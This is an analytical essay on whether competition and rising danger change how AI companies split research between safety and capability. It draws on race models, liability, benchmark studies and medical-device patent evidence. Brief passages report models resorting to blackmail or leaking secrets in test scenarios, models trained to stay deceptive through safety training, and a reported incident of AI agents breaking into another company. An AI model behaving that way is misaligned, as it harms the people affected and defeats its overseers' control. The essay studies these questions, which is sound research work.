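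### What would make danger stop mattering

In the simplest case, firms don't respond to an increase in danger, d, because it is still small. With four firms and only the prize at stake, firms put all their resources into speed whenever d is below about 0.43, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing. With two firms, the limit is one third. Competition therefore widens the range over which danger has no effect, much as bearing only a small share of the harm did for the single developer.

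A more decisive contest further widens the range of d in which firms do no safety work. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the cube of speed, so that a firm 10 percent faster than its only rival wins about 57 percent of the time, instead of 52 percent in the milder contest. Two such firms do no safety work until d passes 0.6, whereas firms in the milder contest raise their safety share from 33 to 44 percent as d rises from 0.5 to 0.6. It therefore matters how much a small technical lead is worth in the real market, which is unknown.

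The response also disappears if a firm's own choices make no difference to whether disaster happens. Let the chance of disaster be D whatever the firm does, perhaps because several others would build the same system anyway. The firm's expected gain is then its chance of winning multiplied by 1 − D. A larger D shrinks that gain but doesn't change which speed is best, so the firm goes as fast as it can whether D is 1 percent or 90 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "cancellation effect" to mean that a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the firm's decision. Its model comes from real options theory, which studies when to make investments that are hard to undo. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

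This assumption is plausible for a small laboratory well behind the leaders, but much less so for the leader, whose models are the most likely source of a new danger and whose safety research applies directly to those models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes remedies that address both parts of the calculation. Liability makes unsafe deployment expensive for the developer responsible, and sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first.

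Much also depends on how bad it is to lose. The same paper considers nations that expect certain doom if they come second, so they prefer a slim chance of surviving by moving first. More danger would hardly change their choice. An older race model, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), allows for firms that would rather see a rival win than suffer a disaster, either because being first isn't worth very much or because they care about the wider economy. These firms still cut safety to improve their chances, and their rivals then do the same, but they have a reason to stop. Companies seem closer to this case than to the nations facing doom, because the runner-up in a software market usually survives.

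### Whether more rivals make it worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop the work if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated, because they had left out one isotope's contribution.

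In Polborn's game, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Beyond some unknown level of looseness, the technology destroys everyone. If no catastrophe follows, looser players have a stronger technology and a better chance of winning. Only the loosest player's choice affects the risk, so anyone more careful gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk. All the players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player that values victory most relative to its fear of catastrophe. If a discovery alarms every developer except that one, developers might not become any more careful.

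For any level short of complete recklessness to last, it must satisfy

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ survival elasticity

N is the number of players, α measures how decisive a technical advantage is, and π is what winning is worth to the boldest player, on a scale where the loss from catastrophe is 1. The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when everyone's loosest limit rises by 1 percent. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, the left side is 0.1 for two players and about 0.043 for ten. The chance of avoiding catastrophe must therefore fall more sharply before two players will hold back than before ten will, so by this condition two players are more reckless. If α is large enough, players drop every restriction even when winning is worth very little to them compared with the loss from catastrophe.

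Polborn is also one of the three economists whose later model implies that more firms make the race riskier. The two results look contradictory, but they probably differ because the models make different assumptions about whose system can cause the disaster. The small contest can illustrate this, again with the loss from disaster equal to the prize.

| Firms | Chance of disaster if only the winner's system can cause it | Chance of disaster if the fastest firm's system can cause it, win or lose |
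|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% |

In the middle column, a firm with nine rivals knows that its own recklessness will matter only if it wins, which is unlikely. In the right-hand column, its recklessness matters in full however many rivals it has, while the gain from a little extra speed shrinks as the field grows. That column shows the most cautious outcome that can last, but complete recklessness can last too, since no firm gains by being careful alone. Frontier models from several companies are in use at the same time, which resembles the right-hand column, whereas a race to a single decisive system would resemble the middle one.

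Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on how many there are. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### When rivals can watch each other

Players in Polborn's model choose once, simultaneously. AI developers see at least some of what their rivals do and can change course, which may allow restraint that a single choice would not. The argument for racing often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about nations, rejects this argument, partly on the grounds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

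In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when it is in firms' interest to hold back. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

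A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If full speed is 1 and safety advances at speed g, the outcome depends on how the effective hazard of racing, measured from the safety threshold, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that both firms give up by keeping pace with safety instead of racing together. If the hazard is below it, the firms are jointly better off racing, so they can't sustain pacing permanently. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so the firms can't sustain a permanent race. Between the cutoffs, they can settle into either pattern.

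With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, starting with one firm slightly ahead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would slow down. Between the cutoffs, the obstacle to slowing down is therefore a lack of trust that the other firm will do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a firm would race even if it expected the other to slow down.

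As danger rises, these firms therefore move from racing to restraint without any government, even though they care only about profits. If they also counted harm to society, they would hold back sooner. The exception, which matters for AI, is when capability is already far above the safety threshold. The leader then races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to disaster meanwhile. Firms may therefore not respond to a danger they recognise late, even though they would have held back if they had recognised it earlier.

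Secrecy also weakens restraint. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model. At moderate hazards, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay between progress and deployment is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before its rival notices. At high hazards, pacing can survive any delay.

Much of the contrast between Fudenberg and Koh's results and Polborn's comes from the leader's position. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the danger depends only on the leader's capability, so the leader lowers the risk for both firms when it pauses. A careful player in Polborn's game has no effect on the risk while another player has looser restrictions. Players in neither game choose how much safety research to do. Polborn's players choose restrictions, which don't directly lower their payoffs, and safety in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* advances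 at its own rate whatever the firms do. The results are about caution and pace, so applying them to whether researchers work on safety or capability requires a further step.

Models differ on how much one careful developer can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule binding everyone would bring. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as before.

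Gan also tries to measure how much of the speed comes from competition. In this scenario, the race to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months, but the same progress would take 69 months under a common limit that serves the laboratories' joint interests. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would lead a laboratory to refuse that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference between these two figures to the contest for commercial leadership.

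That attribution depends on the strength of the contest, which Gan sets rather than measures, choosing it so that the laboratories put half their compute into capability research, as the scenario requires. If the laboratories thought the danger was lower, a weaker contest would be enough to make them race as fast, and Gan's own figures are consistent with this. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit when racing carries a 75 percent risk, but 44 percent when it carries a 25 percent risk. (Both figures are averages, because the result depends on whether one removes the contest or the disregard for rivals first.) Gan also sets the safety share instead of letting the laboratories choose it, so the model can't show whether competition keeps researchers away from safety.

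### Methods that rivals can copy

When a firm discovers how to make its models safer, its rivals may soon learn how too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists such spillovers, along with the large upfront cost of safety research, among the reasons to expect firms to do too little of it. The paper adds that the race for market share unbalances research budgets. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt every AI company's reputation, so a firm that prevents one benefits its rivals too.

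Whether copying discourages safety research depends on the kind of harm the research addresses. If a method mainly prevents embarrassing failures in a firm's own product, rivals who copy it take away an advantage the firm paid for. If the method reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm, the inventor may want rivals to copy it. Suppose each of four laboratories has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would inflict a loss of 100 on each of them, and a new oversight method halves that chance at any laboratory that uses it. If only the inventor uses the method, the inventor's expected loss falls by about 1. If all four use it, the inventor's expected loss falls by about 4 and the group's total expected loss by about 16.

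A method that costs 3 is therefore worth inventing only if the others will adopt it. One that costs 10 isn't worth inventing for any single laboratory, although it would save the group much more than it cost. Even the cheaper method may not be invented for a while, because each laboratory would prefer that another pay for it. The four could share the cost, but they would have to agree on how to divide it, and a laboratory that refused to pay would still benefit.

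### Losses that bankruptcy caps

Liability could make a developer pay for harm to others, but only up to what it owns. If a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But it can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm. Legal scholars call such a company judgment-proof. The prospect of a government bailout would reduce its expected loss further.

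Because of the cap, liability gives a developer some reason to make a catastrophe less likely but very little reason to make it smaller. If the chance of the accident doubled, the company's expected loss would double too, and it would have a stronger reason to look for prevention methods. But its expected loss wouldn't change if the possible damage doubled from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, and it would gain nothing from research that halved the damage to $500 billion, because it would be bankrupt in every case. The cap rises as companies grow, so a laboratory worth $2 trillion has far more to lose in court than a start-up does. No court could award damages after human extinction, so liability can only help prevent it by changing behaviour beforehand.

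### Customers who pay for safety

Small, frequent accidents are different because they drive customers away as well as bringing legal penalties. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build services on it. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation and may be fined.

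The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The agencies then negotiate their fees, can add their own safety training, and compete for customers. More training data reduces the avoidable cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. For instance, an agency might have to quadruple its data to halve that cost.

In this model, competition between the agencies raises their spending on safety, generally above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. Suppose two agencies offer moderately similar services at equal cost, and one invests in safety until its cost per booking, including accidents, falls by a quarter. With an initial cost of 0.4 and a substitutability of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula, its profit before paying for the investment rises from 100 to about 149, while its rival's falls from 100 to about 89. Some of the agency's gain comes from taking its rival's customers,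 so the two together gain only 38. The agency would still spend up to 49 on safety, which could be more than the industry gains.

The provider has a weaker incentive. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. If better training saved the agencies 10 and the provider could recover only half of that in fees, it would spend at most 5. It may invest too little as a result, and extending the model to make the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. A minimum safety standard would raise investment, but a strict one would also cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

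This argument is a good reply to the claim that competition always works against safety, but it depends on two conditions that fit chatbots better than catastrophes: accidents must be common enough to follow a predictable curve as training data grows, and their cost must fall on a firm that can do something about them. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model also assumes that more safety training never makes the system less useful, so its firms never face the choice between speed and safety that underlies Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

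## The view that companies fund only the safety research that pays

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model pay for safer chatbots because accidents lead to lost bookings and fines. An AI developer may set its whole safety budget the same way. If so, it would respond to rising danger by moving research toward preventing failures that could drive away customers, damage its reputation or bring lawsuits, and much less toward preventing rare catastrophes that would harm everyone. The safety share can rise steeply on this view, so the total is weak evidence for or against it, and the kinds of safety research companies do are better evidence.

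Suppose a company is considering two projects that cost $5 million each. One would stop its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice that costs the company $20 million a year in lost business and settlements. The other would reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe by $1 billion. If the company bears 1/1,700 of that harm, as in the earlier calculation for a company worth $2 trillion, the second project saves it about $600,000. If the danger doubles, the project saves $1.2 million, and the company still turns it down. The project would pay for itself only if it prevented more than $8.5 billion of expected harm.

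### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is the best-known attempt to sort companies' safety research by kind, but it covers only papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites by hand and a preprint server by keywords in titles. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's site or its first author worked there. They included only papers about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, which excluded much work on bias and privacy.

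They found 80 papers and put each into the one category that fitted best. (An earlier version missed some papers because of faulty code, which probably explains why the publisher's web summary, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gives 61.)

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Expected effort by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of work that people struggle to check | 31 | No large fall |
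| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or inclinations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources or control | 3 | Some growth |
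| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Replace current methods with ones that are safer from the start | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Build simple models that misbehave on purpose, to study them | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Continued neglect |
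| Control | Keep a model harmless even if it works against its developer | 0 | Some growth |

The last column comes from an analysis of incentives, in which Delaney and colleagues asked whether research in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Model organisms do badly, because a company that builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If the company's products later fail, a court may also hold that it knew about the problem.

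The counts fit these incentives only loosely. Human feedback has strong incentives and the most papers, as the commercial view predicts. But honest AI would be extremely valuable commercially and has only three papers, while interpretability accounts for almost a quarter of the total although its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the interpretability papers better than general corporate incentives do. (They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17, though their total for the category is 19.)

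Published papers are also an imperfect measure of how much research companies do. A company may keep robustness research secret because it would help attackers, or honesty research because it would help competitors. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly an artefact of the search, which missed relevant DeepMind work whose first author worked elsewhere or whose title lacked the right keywords. The dataset also doesn't count capability papers or compare research before and after a rise in danger, so it cannot show whether danger changed what companies research.

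A prominent study published since then shows how hard it is to judge whether these expectations were right. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed models in fictional companies, where they could resort to blackmail or leak secrets. The tests could count as power-seeking research, which Delaney and colleagues expected to grow as models became capable of such behaviour, or as work related to model organisms, which they expected companies to neglect. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used similar scenarios on 21 models and found that models with better scores on knowledge tests tended to behave worse, which fits the reasoning behind the first expectation. A proper check would repeat the original search for papers published after July 2024 and compare each category's share with its earlier one.

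### Research that is both safety and product

These counts are hard to interpret mainly because of training from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made language models much better at doing what users ask.

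A company might therefore fund research on human feedback because it fears losing control of its models, because it wants to beat a rival or because customers like the result. Any of these motives could produce the same papers. The method's revenue today does not show why anyone first funded it, since its commercial value may have become clear only later. Excluding human feedback would remove 31 of the dataset's 80 papers, but including it would count a good deal of product development as safety research.

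Human feedback fails when people can no longer judge a model's work, for example when it writes code too complicated for them to check. One proposed solution is debate, where two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. In 2024, debate was far from useful in a product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer safety methods that were ready to use, because those pay off sooner and more reliably. If danger alone were redirecting research, work on debate and similar methods should grow even without customers for them.

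### Testing whether a safety score measures safety

To measure part of this problem, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how closely a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property, follows its general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety.

The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That sum captured about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse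 order. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
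| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The figure for MT-Bench fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's point that people prefer smarter models. The negative correlations show which problems got worse as models improved, so a response to danger should be easier to see in those areas.

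A small difference in the metric can change how strongly calibration appears to correlate with accuracy. A model that reports 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. So is a model that reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, where lower is better, because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

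The test classifies benchmarks, so it can miss safety gains in individual models. Making one model more truthful without making it more capable is a safety gain, even though TruthfulQA scores track capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can isolate such gains, but they say researchers tend to abandon the practice once a benchmark becomes popular. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and a high one may mean that larger models will fix the problem. In that case, as the companion post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises, safety researchers should work on something else.

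Later work mostly supports the warning but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts.

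Wang and colleagues found that how closely a safety score tracks general knowledge can depend on the scoring rule, even within one benchmark. R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, which is a good reason to distrust small samples. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

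These problems allow a company to claim credit for safety without paying for it. Ren and colleagues object that Google DeepMind reported results from one part of the BBQ benchmark as a safety measure, even though scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison. Company statements about safety scores are therefore poor evidence that research has changed direction.

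### If companies would have done the work anyway

On the commercial view, outside funding may add little to the total amount of safety research. An argument from September 2026 assumes that a company funds safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capability. If a charity then pays for work that the company would have funded, the company does less of it and can spend the savings on racing faster. The argument doesn't apply to work with little commercial use, such as research aimed only at extinction risks.

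Suppose S safety researchers bring a company a commercial benefit of 20√S, and each costs it 1 in salary and lost capability profits. Another researcher is worth 10/√S, so the company stops hiring at 100, where that benefit equals the cost. If outsiders supply the work of 30 researchers, the company employs 70 and the total is still 100.

This result requires commercial demand for safety to stay fixed. If an accident makes customers and courts care half as much again, the benefit becomes 30√S and the company wants 225 researchers. An outsider who designs a test that buyers insist on could have a similar effect. The result also requires outside work to replace the company's own. If outsiders instead find a method that makes each safety researcher twice as productive, then under the original formula the company hires 200, and the amount of safety work quadruples. (If the benefits levelled off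 sooner, the company might hire fewer people and keep the savings.)

In the second half of the argument, demand for safety can change. Visible accidents make companies and governments more worried, which leads to more safety work, then fewer accidents and less worry, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supposedly raised the thermostat's setting by giving companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security.

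But this thermostat responds only to danger people can see. A further claim in the argument is that preventing small accidents may be slightly harmful, because alarming ones could lead to a treaty before AI systems are able to take over. That depends on governments reacting strongly and in time. Even on this argument, their reactions may be late or badly judged, so it seems a weak reason to tolerate accidents.

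Demand can also rise without an accident. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how safety-minded people might get a developer to give up more usefulness for safety. They can produce evidence that changes the developer's beliefs, or valuable employees can threaten to quit. Employees who understand the risks can ask for whatever reduces danger most for a given loss of usefulness, and can tell whether the company has done it. Pressure from regulators, the public or less informed staff works less well, because the company then chooses measures that satisfy those groups. The result may be safety theatre, which an observer could easily mistake for a change in the direction of research.

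### Catastrophe research with little to sell

The prospect of sales doesn't easily explain some safety research. Delaney and colleagues say that Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms, even though Delaney's team rates this category among the least attractive to companies. In one well-known example, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally remained so after standard safety training. Publishing this result doesn't improve a product, and it gives critics evidence that the industry's usual safeguards may fail.

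The beliefs of founders and staff are an obvious explanation for companies' safety research. Concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies. Delaney and colleagues left such beliefs out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which kinds of research these values would favour, and because they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Their forecasts of which research companies will neglect are therefore based only on commercial incentives. If a company published a great deal of work in a category they expected to be neglected, that would count against the commercial view.

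Defenders of the view can answer that this research pays indirectly. For example, impressive interpretability work attracts technical staff, and a company may need to fund research on catastrophe to keep people who would otherwise leave. This is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "pays". If retaining worried employees counts as a commercial motive, their beliefs about danger change the company's research, and this view differs from the first mostly over who has to be worried for the research to change.

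The two explanations predict different outcomes when the worried employees leave. If the research has commercial value, the company should replace them and carry on. If it depends on their beliefs, it should shrink at that company and may reappear at their next employer. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said he would continue his work on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. This is a single case, and OpenAI may have continued some of the work under another name, but it fits the belief explanation somewhat better.

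## How other industries changed their research after accidents and disasters

In several other industries, accidents have suddenly changed how dangerous people believed a product to be, and economists have measured what the manufacturers' researchers did next. Much of the best evidence comes from medical devices, because American manufacturers must report injuries to a regulator and get its permission to sell most new products, which leaves records that outsiders can count.

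### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings to see blood flow in the brain better. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years, and the FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

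Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the scandal to study how fear of a product changes research on it. The scanners had not become more dangerous. The FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules, and the scientific evidence linking scans to cancer strengthened only slightly. But the share of patients who thought that radiation from a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer rose from 3 percent in a 2002 survey to 25 percent in a 2010 survey.

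The study compares two groups of patents on diagnostic devices that use radiation, filed between 2005 and 2015. One group comes from eight technical subclasses concerned with radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, and the other from the 132 subclasses that cover everything else. From 2010 onward, the average safety subclass gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the others (standard error 0.81), an increase of about 110 percent over the roughly 1.63 a year it would otherwise have had. The 95 percent confidence interval for that increase runs from roughly 12 to 207 percent, so the evidence that safety patents increased is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

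Patenting in the safety subclasses doubled, but from a small base. Patenting in the other subclasses was stable, so safety's share of all patents in the field rose from about 3 percent to between 6 and 7 percent.

Companies may have moved engineers to safety from other features of the same scanners, which would shrink the comparison group. Such moves are a change in research direction, which is the subject here, but they would exaggerate the growth in safety research because the comparison would count each one twice, as a gain for safety and as a loss elsewhere. Galasso and Luo therefore tried comparison groups less likely to lose engineers, such as ultrasound machines and medical implants, and found increases of 56 to 87 percent. When they compared safety patents with implant patents and left out every company that worked in both fields, the increase was 36 percent (p = 0.07).

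A patent need not lead to a product, so the study also counted applications to sell new devices. Applications for diagnostic devices that emit radiation rose by about 30 percent relative to those for other devices, or 1.25 a year for each type of device (standard error 0.69). Most of the increase came from applications whose safety summaries mentioned "dose", which rose by 1.09 a year (standard error 0.44). The rest rose by 0.23 a year (standard error 0.58).

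Some of the new safety features were easy to build. Manufacturers added displays that showed the dose and alerts that went off when it passed a limit, and the industry association soon wrote such features into its standards. Adopting iterative reconstruction was more ambitious. This method starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, and it can cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce one slice of the image, while the usual method took 30 seconds. The early products were still slow, and their images looked so artificial that, by one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them.

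Hospitals used scanners less and bought safer ones, which helps explain why manufacturers took on this harder work. After 2010, high-radiation scans for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging. Over the same period, hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, relative to a chest X-ray machine. Regulation explains less of the response, because the FDA's recommendations and the industry's standards covered only the easy features.

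The manufacturers knew about the risk before the accidents. Two industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies had always worked on reducing radiation doses, but that before the accidents physicians mostly wanted to "see more stuff". Research changed direction because customers changed their minds, which supports the view that companies fund safety research when it is profitable. Similarly, an AI laboratory that already believes its models are dangerous might still change its research considerably if its customers came to believe it too.

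Siemens and Philips also increased their safety patents, even though GE and Toshiba had made the scanners that gave the overdoses. The estimate for Philips alone is imprecise. A study that compared GE and Toshiba with their rivals would have missed most of the effect.

### Six million hidden injury reports

In 1999 the FDA began to let makers of certain medical devices report injuries and malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which it did not publish. Even a former head of the agency said he had known nothing about the program. Journalists exposed it in March 2019, and in June the FDA ended it and released about 6 million reports on 102 types of device. The public database held 9 million reports from the same period, so the release made many more injuries and malfunctions public at once.

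Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, compared the types of device that had hidden reports with about 5,000 types that had none, from 2003 to 2023. After the reports were released, applications for new devices of the types with hidden reports fell by 19 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 25 percent. (The percentages are approximate because the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of applications. Most types have no applications in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the calculation must involve some adjustment, such as adding one to every count.) The pandemic began soon after the release, but the fall is still about 16 percent when Covid-related devices and the companies that made them are excluded.

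Companies could have responded because they could no longer hide their own failures or because they learned about their rivals'. The timing helps to separate the two explanations. The FDA started to close the scheme in 2017 but kept the old reports secret until 2019, so companies began to lose the ability to hide new failures about two years before they could read about their rivals' old ones. Applications fell by about 3 percent after 2017, which is indistinguishable from no change, and by a further 17 percent after 2019. Cunningham and Kao conclude that companies mainly reacted to their rivals' reports, from which they learned that a market was riskier or less profitable than they had thought. Applications also fell by about 20 percent for devices that had no hidden reports but used related technology.

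The release also changed the direction of research, but only at some companies. Among those that had not previously sold devices in the affected markets, safety's share of patents rose by 5.3 percentage points (standard error 2.4), a large increase given that the average share was about 3.4 percent. Among companies already active there, it rose by 0.6 points (standard error 0.6). A summary in UCLA Anderson Review, published by the university where Kao works, states that device applications after the release "typically included stronger safety features". The estimates support that claim only for companies new to the affected markets.

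Established companies with reports in the hidden database filed about 27 percent fewer applications than they otherwise would have, with clear falls in the exposed markets and related ones. Applications in unrelated markets did not rise, although Cunningham and Kao describe the change as a shift of research toward less exposed markets. The estimate for unrelated markets is a fall of about 16 percent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. An AI developer would respond similarly if it dropped a risky product without assigning anyone to make the next one safer.

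### Why research grew after one shock and shrank after the other

These results are compatible partly because the 110 percent increase is in patents on safety features, while the 19 percent fall is in new devices of every kind. Suppose an industry has 100 research projects, five of them on safety. After a shock, it drops 24 non-safety projects and starts five more on safety. It now has 81 projects, 19 percent fewer than before, but safety's share has risen from 5 to about 12 percent.

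That doesn't explain why the total number of new products rose for scanners and fell for the devices with hidden reports. Galasso and Luo offer a possible explanation in the scanner paper. When people become more afraid of a product, demand rises for safer versions and falls for riskier ones. Total research is likely to grow if science allows much safer products than those on sale, because companies then have many profitable projects to start. If existing products are already about as safe as they can be, companies start few safer projects, and total research falls because they drop more of the riskier ones. Scanner makers already had a promising method available. The injury reports covered many kinds of devices, and many of their makers probably had no comparable method.

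The kind of information companies received also mattered. The scanner accidents came from wrong settings, and hospitals could say quite precisely what they wanted changed. Companies learned from the released reports that devices like theirs failed more often than they had thought, which gave them reason to leave the market as well as to improve the product.

Cunningham and Kao add that applications fell more in markets with many competing devices, perhaps because a company loses less by leaving such a market. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since markets with few devices had almost no applications to begin with.

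Earlier research on recalls is also mixed. According to the scanner paper's review, one study found that medical device recalls reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at rivals. Another found the opposite when companies withdrew drugs from the market. So it is hard to predict from a product failure alone whether rivals will innovate more or less.

For AI, the theory implies that an alarming discovery would help safety research most when researchers already have a promising method but have neglected it because it is slow or expensive. If nobody knows how to reduce the danger, the same discovery might lead developers to abandon some products or to carry on as before.

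### Lawsuits delay products more than research

Publishing 6 million old reports may have increased companies' risk of being sued, as well as telling them about their rivals. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 and found that public injury reports made mass lawsuits more likely, while reports in the hidden database did not. Lawyers search the public records for possible cases.

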